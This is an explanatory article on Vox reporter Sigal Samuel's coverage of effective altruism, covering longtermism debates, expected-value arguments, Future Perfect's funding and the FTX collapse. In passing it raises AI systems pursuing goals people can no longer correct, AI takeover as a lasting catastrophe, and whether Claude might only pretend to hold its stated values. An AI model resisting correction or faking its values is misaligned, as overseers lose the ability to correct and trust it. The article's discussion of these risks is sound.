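# Sigal Samuel on Effective Altruism and Longtermism

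## Sigal Samuel, Future Perfect and effective altruism

Sigal Samuel is a senior reporter at the American news website Vox, where she writes for the Future Perfect section. Since 2022 she has published articles and interviews about effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most. She criticizes the weight that some of the movement's philosophers give to the far future, the moral philosophy that came under suspicion when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, and the small circle of people who decide what the movement funds.

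Samuel came to effective altruism through philosophy and religion. She has a philosophy degree from McGill University in Montreal, according to Jewish Book Council's *Sigal Samuel*, and a master's in creative writing. Her novel *The Mystics of Mile End* follows a Montreal family through mysticism, madness and mathematics. She was religion editor at The Atlantic before she joined Vox. Interfaith America's *Sigal Samuel* describes her main beat there as "the future of consciousness", which in practice means AI, neuroscience and the ethical problems they raise. She also writes about mental health, poverty and nature. Effective altruism is one of several subjects she covers, and she reports on it by putting objections to the people concerned and printing their answers.

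### From bednets to the far future

*FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy*, a 2022 post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, traces effective altruism back to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", on what people in rich countries owe to the starving. Singer is a utilitarian, someone who holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. The post credits the movement's later shape to two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill.

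Accounts differ on which group the organised movement began with. Quartz's *Effective altruism is trying to save mankind from extinction* starts with the charity assessor GiveWell in 2007, followed by the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2011. In *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*, Dylan Matthews (2022), a Vox journalist and effective altruist, starts with Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give a tenth of their income to effective charities for life.

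The early work focused on poverty and health in poor countries, where a small sum can do a lot of good and donors can count the results. That work continues. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, credits effective altruists with directing $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, or roughly one life per $4,100. Olvera (2026) adds in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that most of those lives are young children's, and that the means include bednets, seasonal malaria medicine and vitamin A.

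This giving rests on the premise that a life counts the same wherever someone lives it. Some of the movement's philosophers extended the premise to time, arguing that future lives matter as much as present ones and that the future could hold far more people than the present. In 2017 MacAskill named the resulting view longtermism. *'Longtermism'* (Steele, 2022) quotes the original definition, which calls positively affecting the long-run future "a key moral priority of our time". Longtermists disagree about how high a priority it is, and Samuel sorts them into weak, strong and "galaxy-brain" varieties according to their answer.

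Effective altruists call the older causes near-termist. These help beings alive now or soon, for example by preventing malaria deaths or giving cash to people in extreme poverty. Samuel (2022) noted in *Effective altruism's most controversial idea* that the movement had long spent most of its money on near-termist causes, with far more going to global health than to AI safety, so the new interest did not simply displace them.

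Longtermists pay most attention to existential risks, threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would therefore qualify even if everybody survived it. In *The Precipice*, Ord stresses the dangers of engineered pandemics and AI. The worry about AI is that systems more capable than people might pursue goals that conflict with ours when nobody could correct them any longer.

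Effective altruists often use expected value to compare causes as different as bednets and AI research. They multiply the value of each possible outcome of a decision by its probability and add up the results. Suppose one charity will certainly save ten people, while a research project has a 1 percent chance of saving 2,000 and otherwise saves no one. The charity's expected value is ten lives and the project's is twenty. Someone who goes by expected value alone will fund the project, even though it will very probably save no one. Counting future generations makes the possible benefit enormously larger, and much of the argument over longtermism is about whether the method still leads to sensible decisions in such cases.

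Earning to give, which comes from the same way of thinking, is the career advice to take a high-paying job in order to donate much of the income. Its best-known follower was FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, who as a student wanted to work for animal welfare. In Samuel's account, which Daily Nous quotes, MacAskill argued over lunch that a lucrative career and large donations would do more good, and Bankman-Fried went into finance and later into crypto.

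All this reached a wide public in 2022. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out in August to heavy media coverage and an endorsement from Elon Musk. Earlier that year Carrick Flynn, whom MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) calls the movement's first political candidate, lost a Democratic primary in Oregon, where many voters found his concern with future disasters far-fetched. The public has since come to associate the movement even more with such concerns. Olvera, a former diplomat who attended an EA conference in 2017, complains that the people who funded bednets are now famous for saying that AI will kill everyone, a view many members do not hold. In September 2026 the US Department of War posted that its focus was "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Singer replied in an October article.

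### A news section with a philosophy

Future Perfect opened on 15 October 2018 under Matthews and Elbert Ventura, Vox's senior policy editor. Matthews had already written for Vox about effective altruism and about donating a kidney to a stranger. Interviewed for Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018), he said that ordinary news sections gave too little attention to animal welfare and to some subjects with large effects on people, and that "the lens of effective altruism" was a good way to reach them. The first day's articles included a Q&A with Bill Gates, an analysis of routes out of extreme poverty and an article on epidemics by the official who had run the Obama administration's Ebola response.

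Philanthropy partly funded Future Perfect from the start, with the Rockefeller Foundation giving $380,000 over 14 months to launch the section. Kelsey Piper, one of its first writers, recalls in her talk *Future Perfect* that she first heard rumours of the project at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, where Matthews was telling people about the Rockefeller money. The section's ties to the movement were personal as well as intellectual. *Future Perfect*, an entry on the movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, lists the later major donors as James McClave in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators in 2020–2021 and the BEMC Foundation from 2021 to 2023. Animal Charity Evaluators does for animal charities roughly what GiveWell does for global health, so at least one donor shared the movement's approach.

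Matthews says that effective altruism "inspired" Future Perfect, but that the section does not belong to the movement. He is an effective altruist, but his editor and most of the staff are not. They all choose stories by importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how much extra effort could achieve) and neglectedness (how few people are already working on the problem), the same tests effective altruists use to choose causes. Outsiders sometimes describe the section as part of the movement. For example, on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the AI critic Alex Hanna introduced Future Perfect as Vox's "Effective Altruist thing". That description fits the section's choice of topics reasonably well, but not most of its staff.

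### The Bankman-Fried grant

In August 2022, Future Perfect received a $200,000 grant from Building a Stronger Future, the Bankman-Fried family's foundation, for a reporting project in 2023. Matthews wrote that, under the terms, Future Perfect owned its content and kept its editorial independence, as it does with all its grants. Vox put the project on hold after FTX failed in November.

Readers learned of the grant in stages. Samuel's article on longtermism, published within weeks of the award, included a bracketed disclosure in a passage on Bankman-Fried's charitable spending. The disclosure named the foundation and its connection to Bankman-Fried, but not the sum. Matthews gave the amount, the month and the terms in December, after the collapse. The following month, Samuel conducted an interview for the podcast The Gray Area, *Can effective altruism be redeemed?* (2023), and the episode's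 notes again mentioned the grant and the pause.

Matthews said the money had not helped the section's reporting at all and had put its reputation at risk, and that with hindsight he wished they had never taken it. But he would not call the decision wrong given what they knew in August, when newsrooms were short of money and there was little sign that Bankman-Fried's was ill-gotten. About a week later, a Vox Media spokesperson told CNN that Future Perfect would give the balance to a restitution fund if someone set one up, according to Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant*. By then Future Perfect had spent $14,000 (Mediaite prints "suspended", almost certainly a slip for "spent"), leaving $186,000. ProPublica (2022), an investigative newsroom with a three-year, $5 million grant from the same foundation, announced on 20 December that it would return the $1.6 million already received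 and end the relationship.

Future Perfect's ties to effective altruism plainly helped Samuel get answers as a critic. For the longtermism article she interviewed MacAskill; Hilary Greaves, the Oxford philosopher who wrote the academic case for strong longtermism with him; Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder; and Carla Zoe Cremer, one of the movement's sharpest critics. The article therefore quotes the defenders' replies alongside the objections, and some of those replies concede a good deal. A reporter from a publication that the movement regarded as hostile might have had to work from books and press statements.

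Samuel published an article criticising longtermism, and raising concerns about Bankman-Fried's money, while he was still rich and widely admired and the grant to Future Perfect still stood. This counts against the simple suspicion that a section with EA's money and EA's criteria will go easy on EA. A subtler influence is harder to rule out. Matthews described the purpose of the Bankman-Fried foundations' money as coverage and political action "around improving the long-term trajectory of humanity". A funder with that aim need not dictate conclusions, because it benefits when journalists treat the long-term future as a leading subject, even if some of them are sceptical. After November 2022 the pressure was to be harder on EA, since a section embarrassed by its donor has a reason to show distance.

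None of this settles whether Samuel's arguments are sound. Readers can check an argument about expected value without knowing who funded the article. The funding matters more when they have to rely on the reporter's judgement, such as about whom to interview and which quotations to print.

### The articles in order

The main pieces run from September 2022 to 2025, with the later ones turning from the movement itself to beliefs about AI.

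- On 6 September 2022 Vox published *Effective altruism's most controversial idea*, in which Samuel separates the forms of longtermism and asks which of them a reasonable person could accept.
- *Effective altruism gave rise to Sam Bankman-Fried. Now it's facing a moral reckoning* followed on 16 November 2022, days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and turned to the movement's share of responsibility.
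- On 23 January 2023 Samuel, as guest host of the Vox podcast The Gray Area, spent an hour with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell and then head of Open Philanthropy; the written version is *How to reform effective altruism after Sam Bankman-Fried*.
- *Silicon Valley's vision for AI? It's religion, repackaged*, of 7 September 2023, compared hopes and fears about AI with religious ideas of salvation and doom, and ended up on Preaching Today, a website that supplies illustrations for sermons.
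- In 2025 came an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley; it circulated both as *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* and, in the newsletter Vox's *The philosophy to shrimp pipeline*, as *"AI will kill everyone" is not an argument. It's a worldview*.

On 28 January 2026 Samuel returned to AI and moral philosophy with *Claude has an 80-page "soul document." Is that enough to make it good?* She interviewed Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, about the moral education of a chatbot, and pressed her on whether the document shapes Claude's values or only the values Claude pretends to have.

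## The case against strong longtermism

Effective altruists sometimes ask one another where they get off "the train to Crazy Town", meaning how far they will follow an argument to increasingly strange conclusions. Samuel organises her September 2022 article around that question and describes three stops. The first, weak longtermism, is the view that the long-term future matters more than we now acknowledge and that we should do more for it. The second, strong longtermism, is the view that it matters more than anything else. The last, galaxy-brain longtermism, adds that we should take big risks to make the far future utopian.

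Samuel does not object to weak longtermism. Anyone who wants to spare people in 2100 the effects of climate change already holds it, she writes, and so do the Indigenous communities that weigh a decision by its effects seven generations on. In her view, many of longtermism's fiercest critics attack the stronger versions and think they have refuted the weak one, which they probably share. She partly blames the philosophers, since the same few ideas lead readers from the weak version to the most extreme. MacAskill's position shows how easily the confusion arises. *What We Owe the Future* mostly recommends what a weak longtermist would recommend, but he told Samuel that he was "sympathetic" to the strong view and thought it probably right. He also said he was terrified of powerful people taking his ideas much further than he meant.

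### A quadrillion people

The argument for strong longtermism depends mostly on multiplying the number of possible future people by the probability that they will exist. In their 2019 working paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill suppose that about ten billion people live in each century and that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years. If humanity lasted that long, a hundred quadrillion people would live in the future. They give this a 1 percent chance, which leaves one quadrillion in expectation, about 100,000 times the present population. Samuel gives the quadrillion as the number who will live if we last, then applies the 1 percent to that, so she discounts twice. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, because 1 percent of a quadrillion is ten trillion, which is still more than a thousand people for everyone alive today.

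If people count equally whenever they live, future people account for most of the total value at stake. It does not yet follow that we should act for their sake, because we might be unable to affect them. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for what they later called persistent states, which would last a very long time once the world entered them. Extinction is the obvious example. Another might be rule by an artificial superintelligence with bad goals, or by a dictator who controls one. Making such a state slightly less likely changes the far future in expectation, even if we can't foresee anything else about it.

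In their 2021 revision of *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill compare the cost of saving lives with bednets and by reducing the risk from AI. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe this century and estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would remove a hundredth of that risk, lowering the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. At that rate, $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. The number of lives this saves depends on how many people will live in the future, so they do the calculation for three different population sizes.

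| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Under the smallest population estimate, humans never settle space and no machine is ever conscious. On that estimate, asteroid detection is much less cost-effective than bednets and pandemic work is slightly less cost-effective, so the case for strong longtermism depends entirely on AI safety work, for which the evidence is weakest. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of that work.

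In the 2019 version, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that when evaluating an action, we can often "simply ignore" its effects over the first century, or even the first thousand years, using those effects only to break ties. They cut the sentence from the revision. When Samuel asked why, MacAskill said they had feared it was "misleading" to the public. She responds that the sentence accurately describes what happens when someone takes the argument to its logical conclusion.

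MacAskill's fear had some basis. In 2020 a blog post, *against longtermism*, had presented the view as a philosophy of ignoring whatever happens in the next 100 to 1,000 years, though the deleted sentence was about how to find the best option, not whose suffering matters. But the revision keeps that sentence's procedure, in more careful words. Greaves and MacAskill now define strong longtermism by two conditions on the most important decisions we face: every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and it does much more good there than in the near future. Where the first condition holds, they write, one can identify the near-best options by looking in the first instance only at far-future effects.

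### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Samuel takes her main example of fanaticism from a philosopher critical of the view. Someone must choose between rescuing a million people now and lowering the risk of early human extinction by 0.0001 percentage points, which amounts to a one-in-a-million chance of saving at least 8 trillion lives. The second option saves at least 8 million lives in expectation, eight times as many as the first, so by expected value they should let the million people die. In 999,999 cases out of a million they will have done so for nothing, which Samuel finds ludicrous.

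MacAskill told Samuel that he would not endorse longtermism either if it rested on vanishingly small probabilities. He said it doesn't, because AI researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5 percent, which would make it a more likely cause of death than a car crash. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) defends *What We Owe the Future* similarly, suggesting that the chance of affecting the far future is more like 1 percent than one in a hundred million.

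Five percent is the estimated size of the danger, but a donor needs to know how much a donation reduces it. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion lowers AI risk by one in 100,000, so $10,000 lowers it by one in ten billion. (Their passage on fanaticism gives the same result but prints the larger sum as $10 billion, which would make the result one in a hundred billion.) The closest everyday precaution they find is fastening a seatbelt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that anyone does it for that reason. They end by listing fanaticism among the weakest points in their case. MacAskill was much more confident when he spoke with Samuel than in the paper he wrote with Greaves.

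A better reply is to consider many donors together. Suppose 100,000 donors each decline to give $10,000 because a one-in-ten-billion reduction in the risk that everyone dies is too small to bother with. Together they have declined to spend $1 billion on a one-in-100,000 reduction. People wear helmets on a 35-mile bicycle ride to guard against a smaller risk, one in a million. If spending the $1 billion is sensible, and each donation buys a proportional part of the reduction, it is hard to see how each donation can be foolish. Governments can fund the whole reduction at once, and Schmidt and Barrett (2023) argue in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

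One could also refuse fanatical gambles on principle, but Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue, as Greaves and MacAskill report, that this has unwelcome consequences. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose we start with a certainty of saving a million lives, then repeatedly make the chance 1 percent smaller and the number of lives ten times larger. Each step looks like an improvement, but after about 1,400 steps the chance is below one in a million. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must either reject some step, and so turn down ten times as many lives because the chance is 1 percent smaller, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas add that such a person's choices would depend strangely on remote things that those choices cannot affect. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, finds that last part of the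 argument instructive but not persuasive, so Samuel's refusal remains a respectable position.

### Predicting a thousand years ahead

Samuel also objects that we cannot reliably predict what effects our actions will have in one year, let alone 1,000. Greaves and MacAskill agree about most actions. Crossing the road a minute later may change who meets whom and, eventually, who is born, but we have no reason to expect those effects to be good rather than bad, so they cancel out in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill recommend actions whose benefits might persist far into the future, such as establishing international norms on nuclear weapons or rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

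This reply works rather well for extinction. We can know that an extinct species will not recover without knowing what people in the year 3000 will want. Even Piper, who doubts most of MacAskill's proposals, grants this in her review of his book, also titled *What We Owe The Future*. She points out that GiveWell has studied deworming tablets for more than a decade and narrowed its uncertainty only a little, so she is sceptical that anyone can steer moral values across millennia. But people can build better protective equipment and wastewater surveillance now, and these make it less likely that a pandemic kills everyone.

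It is harder to know whether an action will make the long-term future better or worse. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who could not have foreseen the scientific revolution and might have spread Christianity by force instead. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) gives a modern example. Faster economic growth might get humanity through a dangerous period sooner, or it might bring advanced AI before the governments and companies in charge have become wiser. Greaves and Tarsney cannot tell whether it would raise or lower the total risk.

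Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to assume that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That seems fair, but the case for strong longtermism also depends on the size of the benefit. They show how the case could fail. If the lowest estimate of future population is right, the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 0.001 percent, and $1 billion of spending removes only 0.001 percent of that risk, then $100 spent on AI safety saves a thousandth of a life, less than it would save if spent on bednets. They consider this combination of assumptions unreasonable, but concede that the issue is contentious.

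### People who need help now

Samuel's third objection, which she calls probably the most intuitive, is that it seems unjust, even a mark of privilege, to pass over people living in misery today for people who do not exist yet. This will not persuade a strict utilitarian, for whom only total welfare counts. MacAskill does not identify simply as a utilitarian, and he accepts that we must not violate present people's rights in order to help future people. But he told Samuel that moving some spending from present people to longtermist causes violates nobody's rights. She replies that withholding money for health care or housing harms people by omission, and that this may be wrong if health care and housing are basic rights in a world this rich.

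Greaves shares the unease but doesn't draw the same conclusion. She told Samuel that she feels awful whenever she walks past a homeless person, but still thinks she is right to give where her money does more good. She said that putting so much effort into existential risk, and probably achieving nothing, felt "like you're standing on a pin over a chasm".

Greaves and MacAskill argue that one need not be a consequentialist to accept strong longtermism. When the stakes are very high, they say, one ought to choose something close to the best option if doing so neither violates a serious moral constraint nor requires a large personal sacrifice, and a donor choosing between charities is in that position. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, disputes that strong longtermism fits so many moral theories. On an anti-aggregative view, we compare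 people's claims one at a time instead of adding them up. A child who will die without a bednet has a strong claim on us. Each future person has a much weaker claim, because the chance that our money makes any difference to them is minute, and no number of such claims outweighs the child's.

Greaves and MacAskill answer that this reasoning would also have excused a Briton from fighting in the Second World War, since one more soldier hardly changed any other individual's prospects. They admit in a footnote, though, that none of their examples involves forgoing a chance to save many identified people, and that the difference may matter. (A bednet donor cannot name the children either, which weakens the contrast somewhat.)

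Alexander wished MacAskill had answered the complaint directly. Calling it insensitive to worry about future people while present people suffer assumes that present people come first, which is the point in dispute. Vox also published the opposing view. The notes to its podcast *Who decides how we'll save the future?*, on which MacAskill was Samuel's guest, list her article beside one whose title says that longtermist goals "don't hurt people in the present". Samuel granted that in September 2022 the movement had about $26.6 billion behind it, enough to fund projects for both present and future people.

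### Does the strong view shrink to the weak one?

Samuel argues that once longtermists promise to avoid relying on tiny probabilities and to fund only what looks good in most versions of the future, they have in practice returned to weak longtermism. She also points to the last page of *What We Owe the Future*, where MacAskill asks how much the present should sacrifice for future generations and writes, "I don't know the answer to this." Without an answer, she says, strong longtermism is intergenerational justice "just with more math".

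But those promises only limit which projects qualify, not how much money they should get, and Greaves and Tarsney show how widely answers to that second question can differ. They assume that the world spends about $1 billion a year, or 0.001 percent of its GDP, on reducing existential risk, and that returns are logarithmic, so that doubling the spending halves the good an extra dollar does. If an extra dollar spent on reducing this risk now does ten times as much good as one given to the very poor, the best level of spending is under 1 percent of world GDP. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71 percent, which leaves roughly $3,571 a year per person for everything else. The projects could be the same in both cases, and each could look as robustly good as Samuel asks.

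According to Greaves and Tarsney, some longtermists put the ratio at ten or less and others at 10,000 or more. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety imply a ratio of 4,000 even with their smallest estimate of the future population. In the logarithmic model, the optimal spending at that ratio would be half of world GDP. The match is rough, because one comparison uses bednets and the other uses cash. But Greaves and MacAskill argue only about the next dollar spent, and say they aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10 percent of its GDP this way.

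So Samuel's inference fails, though her conclusion may still be true if returns fall fast enough. She is right that the view's leading defenders have not said how much the present should give up. For a single donor, weak and strong longtermism already differ sharply. A weak longtermist can split a donation between malaria and AI safety, while a strong longtermist who accepts the figures above has no reason to give the next dollar to malaria.

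Strong longtermism might be redundant for another reason. Ajeya Cotra told Samuel that she works on AI risk without being much of a longtermist, because the danger could arrive within decades, and Alexander makes the same point about pandemics and nuclear war. Whether the case for reducing such a risk still depends on future people is a matter of how large the risk is. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of 0.1 percent, spending $1 billion saves 80,000 of them in expectation, at $12,500 each, and bednets save lives for a third of that. On the 5 percent estimate that MacAskill gave Samuel, the same $1 billion saves four million people at $250 each, which is cheaper than bednets even if only people alive today are counted. If MacAskill relies on the higher estimate to escape fanaticism, he therefore has less need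 of longtermism to justify work on AI risk.

Others have openly tried to narrow the doctrine. David Manheim's *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* (2021) proposes giving the long and short term roughly similar value, and Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* (2021) suggests that the strong view holds in fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. Thorstad later edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Greaves and Jacob Barrett. The collection keeps MacAskill's original definition of longtermism, which a weak longtermist could accept, but opens the debate with Greaves and MacAskill's case for the strong version. Samuel's article turns instead to worldview diversification and Carla Zoe Cremer's call for democratic control.

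### Making happy people

The argument leading to the third station relies on population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different people. On the total view, adding people with good lives makes the world better. MacAskill at first found this unintuitive but later accepted it. In *What We Owe the Future*, he concludes that if future people are well enough off, a civilisation that is twice as long or twice as large is twice as good, and he derives from this a moral case for settling space. Nick Bostrom extends the reasoning further, to vast numbers of happy people living in computer simulations.

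Samuel objects that this treats well-being as valuable in itself, apart from anyone who has it, which she regards as a category error. She cares about well-being because there are creatures who feel it. She sides with the philosopher Jan Narveson, who favoured making people happy but was neutral about creating happy people.

Climate change, her own example of ordinary concern for the future, is a problem for this objection. A serious climate policy changes where people live, whom they meet and when they conceive, so after a few generations different people exist. A woman who suffers in a hot 2150 would never have existed under the policy that kept 2150 cool. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. If well-being matters only when we make particular people better or worse off, our emissions harm almost nobody in that century, and weak longtermism loses its best example.

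Samuel could repair the objection by adopting a wide person-affecting view, on which we match the people in one future with those in another and compare how well they live, even if they are different individuals. A cool 2150 then counts as better than a hot one, while extra people can still count for nothing. But Greaves and MacAskill point out that such views tend to agree with the total view about AI takeover or permanent dictatorship, where a large population exists either way and the question is how well it lives. Rejecting the total view therefore removes much of the case for preventing extinction, but not the case for strong longtermism based on preventing these outcomes.

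Miserable lives are a further difficulty for Samuel's view. Alexander asks the reader to imagine having a child who will certainly be in torment for its entire life. Having such a child seems plainly wrong, although the child does not exist when the parents decide. If future misery counts against creating someone, it is natural to ask why future happiness does not count in favour. Samuel's charge of a category error doesn't answer this, because a happy child's well-being would belong to a creature who feels it, just as the other child's pain would. She also needs the principle philosophers call the Asymmetry, that we ought to avoid creating bad lives but need not create good ones. Many people find it plausible, but she does not argue for it.

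In *The Problem with Longtermism*, Hyde (2023) criticizes several of MacAskill's arguments against neutrality, the view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. One argument draws on a survey in which people said that creating happy people is good and creating unhappy people is bad. Hyde reasonably replies that a survey of opinions cannot show which opinion is true. Another argument comes from the philosopher John Broome. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a mild illness and a good life, or the same child in full health. Neutrality implies that both worlds with a child are exactly as good as the world without one, and therefore as good as each other, but the world with the healthy child is clearly better.

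Hyde calls this circular. A more promising answer is to question an assumption Hyde mentions, that if neither of two worlds is better, they must be equally good. Samuel could say that a world with an extra happy person and a world without one cannot be ranked against each other. This would preserve neutrality, but it would also make a great many pairs of possible futures impossible to compare.

The total view has ugly consequences of its own. In Alexander's version of a famous argument, five billion people live at happiness 100, the maximum. Adding five billion more at 80 harms nobody, and giving all ten billion 95 then raises the average. Each change looks like an improvement, but enough repetitions lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, in which a trillion people live at 0.01, barely better off than if they had never lived. MacAskill and 28 other philosophers signed a statement saying that leading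 to this conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a theory. Alexander would rather refuse the first step and stay with the original five billion, even if that leaves some happiness uncreated.

### Manifest Destiny

The duty to settle the stars reminds Samuel of Manifest Destiny, the nineteenth-century doctrine that the United States was meant to expand across North America. She worries that stakes so high could justify almost anything. She quotes the philosopher Isaiah Berlin on utopians, who think no sacrifice is too great if it makes mankind happy forever, and she pictures longtermists racing to build human-level AI despite regarding it as a top existential risk. MacAskill imagined such a person for her, a Silicon Valley enthusiast who would accept a 5 percent chance of dying for a 10 percent chance of a blissful utopia. He called the galaxy-brain view mistaken and said that safety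 might require delaying human-level AI, perhaps beyond his own lifetime.

The total view supports him, because a century's delay loses only one ten-millionth of a billion-year future, so waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than that. The enthusiast is in a hurry because he wants to see utopia himself, and the total view gives that wish almost no weight. Samuel is right that the view favours an enormous civilisation, but the view is a poor argument for rushing towards one. Greaves and MacAskill also deny that a good long-run outcome would have justified the guillotine. They say that constraints as serious as those it violated are close to absolute, and that a less bloody route almost always achieves about as much.

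Samuel then asked MacAskill whether it was realistic to expect excitable technologists to grasp the difference between a future that matters enormously and one that overrides every other moral constraint, or whether the distinction was too subtle by half. "Yeah," he said, "too subtle by half ... maybe that's accurate." A month earlier, Musk had endorsed the book on Twitter, calling it "a close match for my philosophy".

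## What the FTX collapse showed about effective altruism

MacAskill had lunch with Bankman-Fried in 2012 and recommended that he earn to give. MacAskill was touring campuses at the time to give talks for 80,000 Hours, an organisation he had set up to advise people on doing good with their careers. He described the meeting in a 2024 podcast interview, *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*. Bankman-Fried later said that he asked some animal charities whether they would rather have his time or his money. About six months after the lunch, at a vegan conference, he told MacAskill that he had an internship at a quantitative trading firm.

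FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. It had lent customers' deposits to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, which lost the money in crypto deals. The New Yorker's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* put the loss at eight to ten billion dollars, possibly more. Bankman-Fried's spokesperson blamed a market crash and said he had never knowingly used deposits to support trades. A jury convicted him of fraud and money laundering in November 2023, as the New Statesman (2023) reported. A judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

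### Ends and means

Five days after the bankruptcy, Samuel argued in Vox that the scandal should make effective altruists question their philosophical foundations. Two of her reasons concern the moral theory directly. The first is that maximising the good is dangerous for anyone who is unsure what the good is. The second is that the movement's claim to improve on commonsense morality drowned out its leaders' warnings that the ends do not justify the means.

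MacAskill had already given a different diagnosis on Twitter. If Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had deceived their customers, he wrote, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community", which had for years stressed honesty and respect for ordinary moral limits. He posted passages from his own book as evidence. But he accepted one kind of responsibility, because some of FTX's goodwill came from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting. He said he was ashamed if that goodwill had "laundered fraud".

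These two accounts are compatible. MacAskill is right that the warnings existed, and Samuel complains that they had little influence compared with everything else the movement taught. At the lunch, for example, a student who wanted to help animals was told that the obvious way of doing so was a mistake and that he should go to a trading floor instead. The advice may well have been good. But someone who has been taught repeatedly that ordinary moral intuition gives the wrong answer will want to know why he should trust it about lying, and telling him that integrity matters doesn't explain that.

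According to one of the passages MacAskill posted, it is "plausibly" wrong to do harm even when the harm brings about the best outcome. Daily Nous doubts that he believes anything so simple, since any moral philosopher can think of counterexamples. That doubt is a little unfair, because most people who believe in moral limits make exceptions when the stakes are extreme. But a longtermist who counts future generations by the quadrillion can find extreme stakes almost anywhere.

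### Karnofsky's essay

Holden Karnofsky made much of Samuel's first argument ten weeks before the bankruptcy, in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. He writes that he used to think critics should aim at the community, because nobody could sensibly object to doing the most good possible, but that he has changed his mind.

He argues that maximising something means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are really sure you have picked the right thing. Effective altruists try to maximise the good, but they can't reliably define or measure it, and they disagree about what it is. Some longtermists think a future with more people is better, while others believe nearly the opposite. If both groups pursued their goals without restraint, they would have to treat each other as enemies.

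Karnofsky also worries about honesty. It is unclear whether utilitarianism requires a fundraiser to be candid when candour would reduce donations, or to keep a promise when breaking it would free up time for better work. If 80 percent of the movement's utilitarians concluded that their theory supports honesty and 20 percent concluded that it doesn't, Karnofsky thinks the community would be noticeably dishonest. He also thinks the minority's behaviour might change the calculation for everyone else, since honesty works better where it is common.

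In September 2022 Karnofsky believed that effective altruists mostly avoided these dangers. In his view, they took jobs with unusual goals but ordinary methods, gave away more than most people, perhaps stopped eating meat, and otherwise lived much as they would have anyway. He credited this to their good judgement and mixed values, because he thought the movement's ideas offered too little guidance. He wrote that effective altruists' integrity was probably "more despite utilitarianism than because of it". That is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's statement that the movement's principles ruled out what Bankman-Fried did.

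A utilitarian can reply that all this describes maximising badly. Liars lose the trust they need, so anyone who really wants the most good will be honest. Philosophers distinguish a standard of rightness from a method of deciding. The right act may be the one with the best consequences, even though people who calculate consequences case by case do worse than people who follow rules. Karnofsky agrees that dishonesty would probably defeat most of the movement's aims, but doubts that this argument is strong enough to keep everyone honest. A person who keeps promises only because doing so usually has better consequences will break one when he is confident that this case is an exception, and a man whose company is about to fail has a strong motive to believe that it is.

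One reader objected, in a comment on the essay, that most of the pressure on effective altruists pushes them towards moderation. They want to be liked, they grew up with ordinary morality, they want normal family lives, and the movement wants to look less weird to outsiders. That seems right for most members, but less so for a donor the movement had come to depend on, because the people whose disapproval might have restrained him also wanted his money.

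When Samuel interviewed him for The Gray Area in January 2023, Karnofsky conceded that doing the most good possible is a good idea in moderation. He compared it to running, where a faster time is better but a runner can care about other things too. He said he had never accepted that the value of future generations trumps every other way of helping people, and that he was more convinced that the world should pay attention to pandemics and AI than he was of longtermism.

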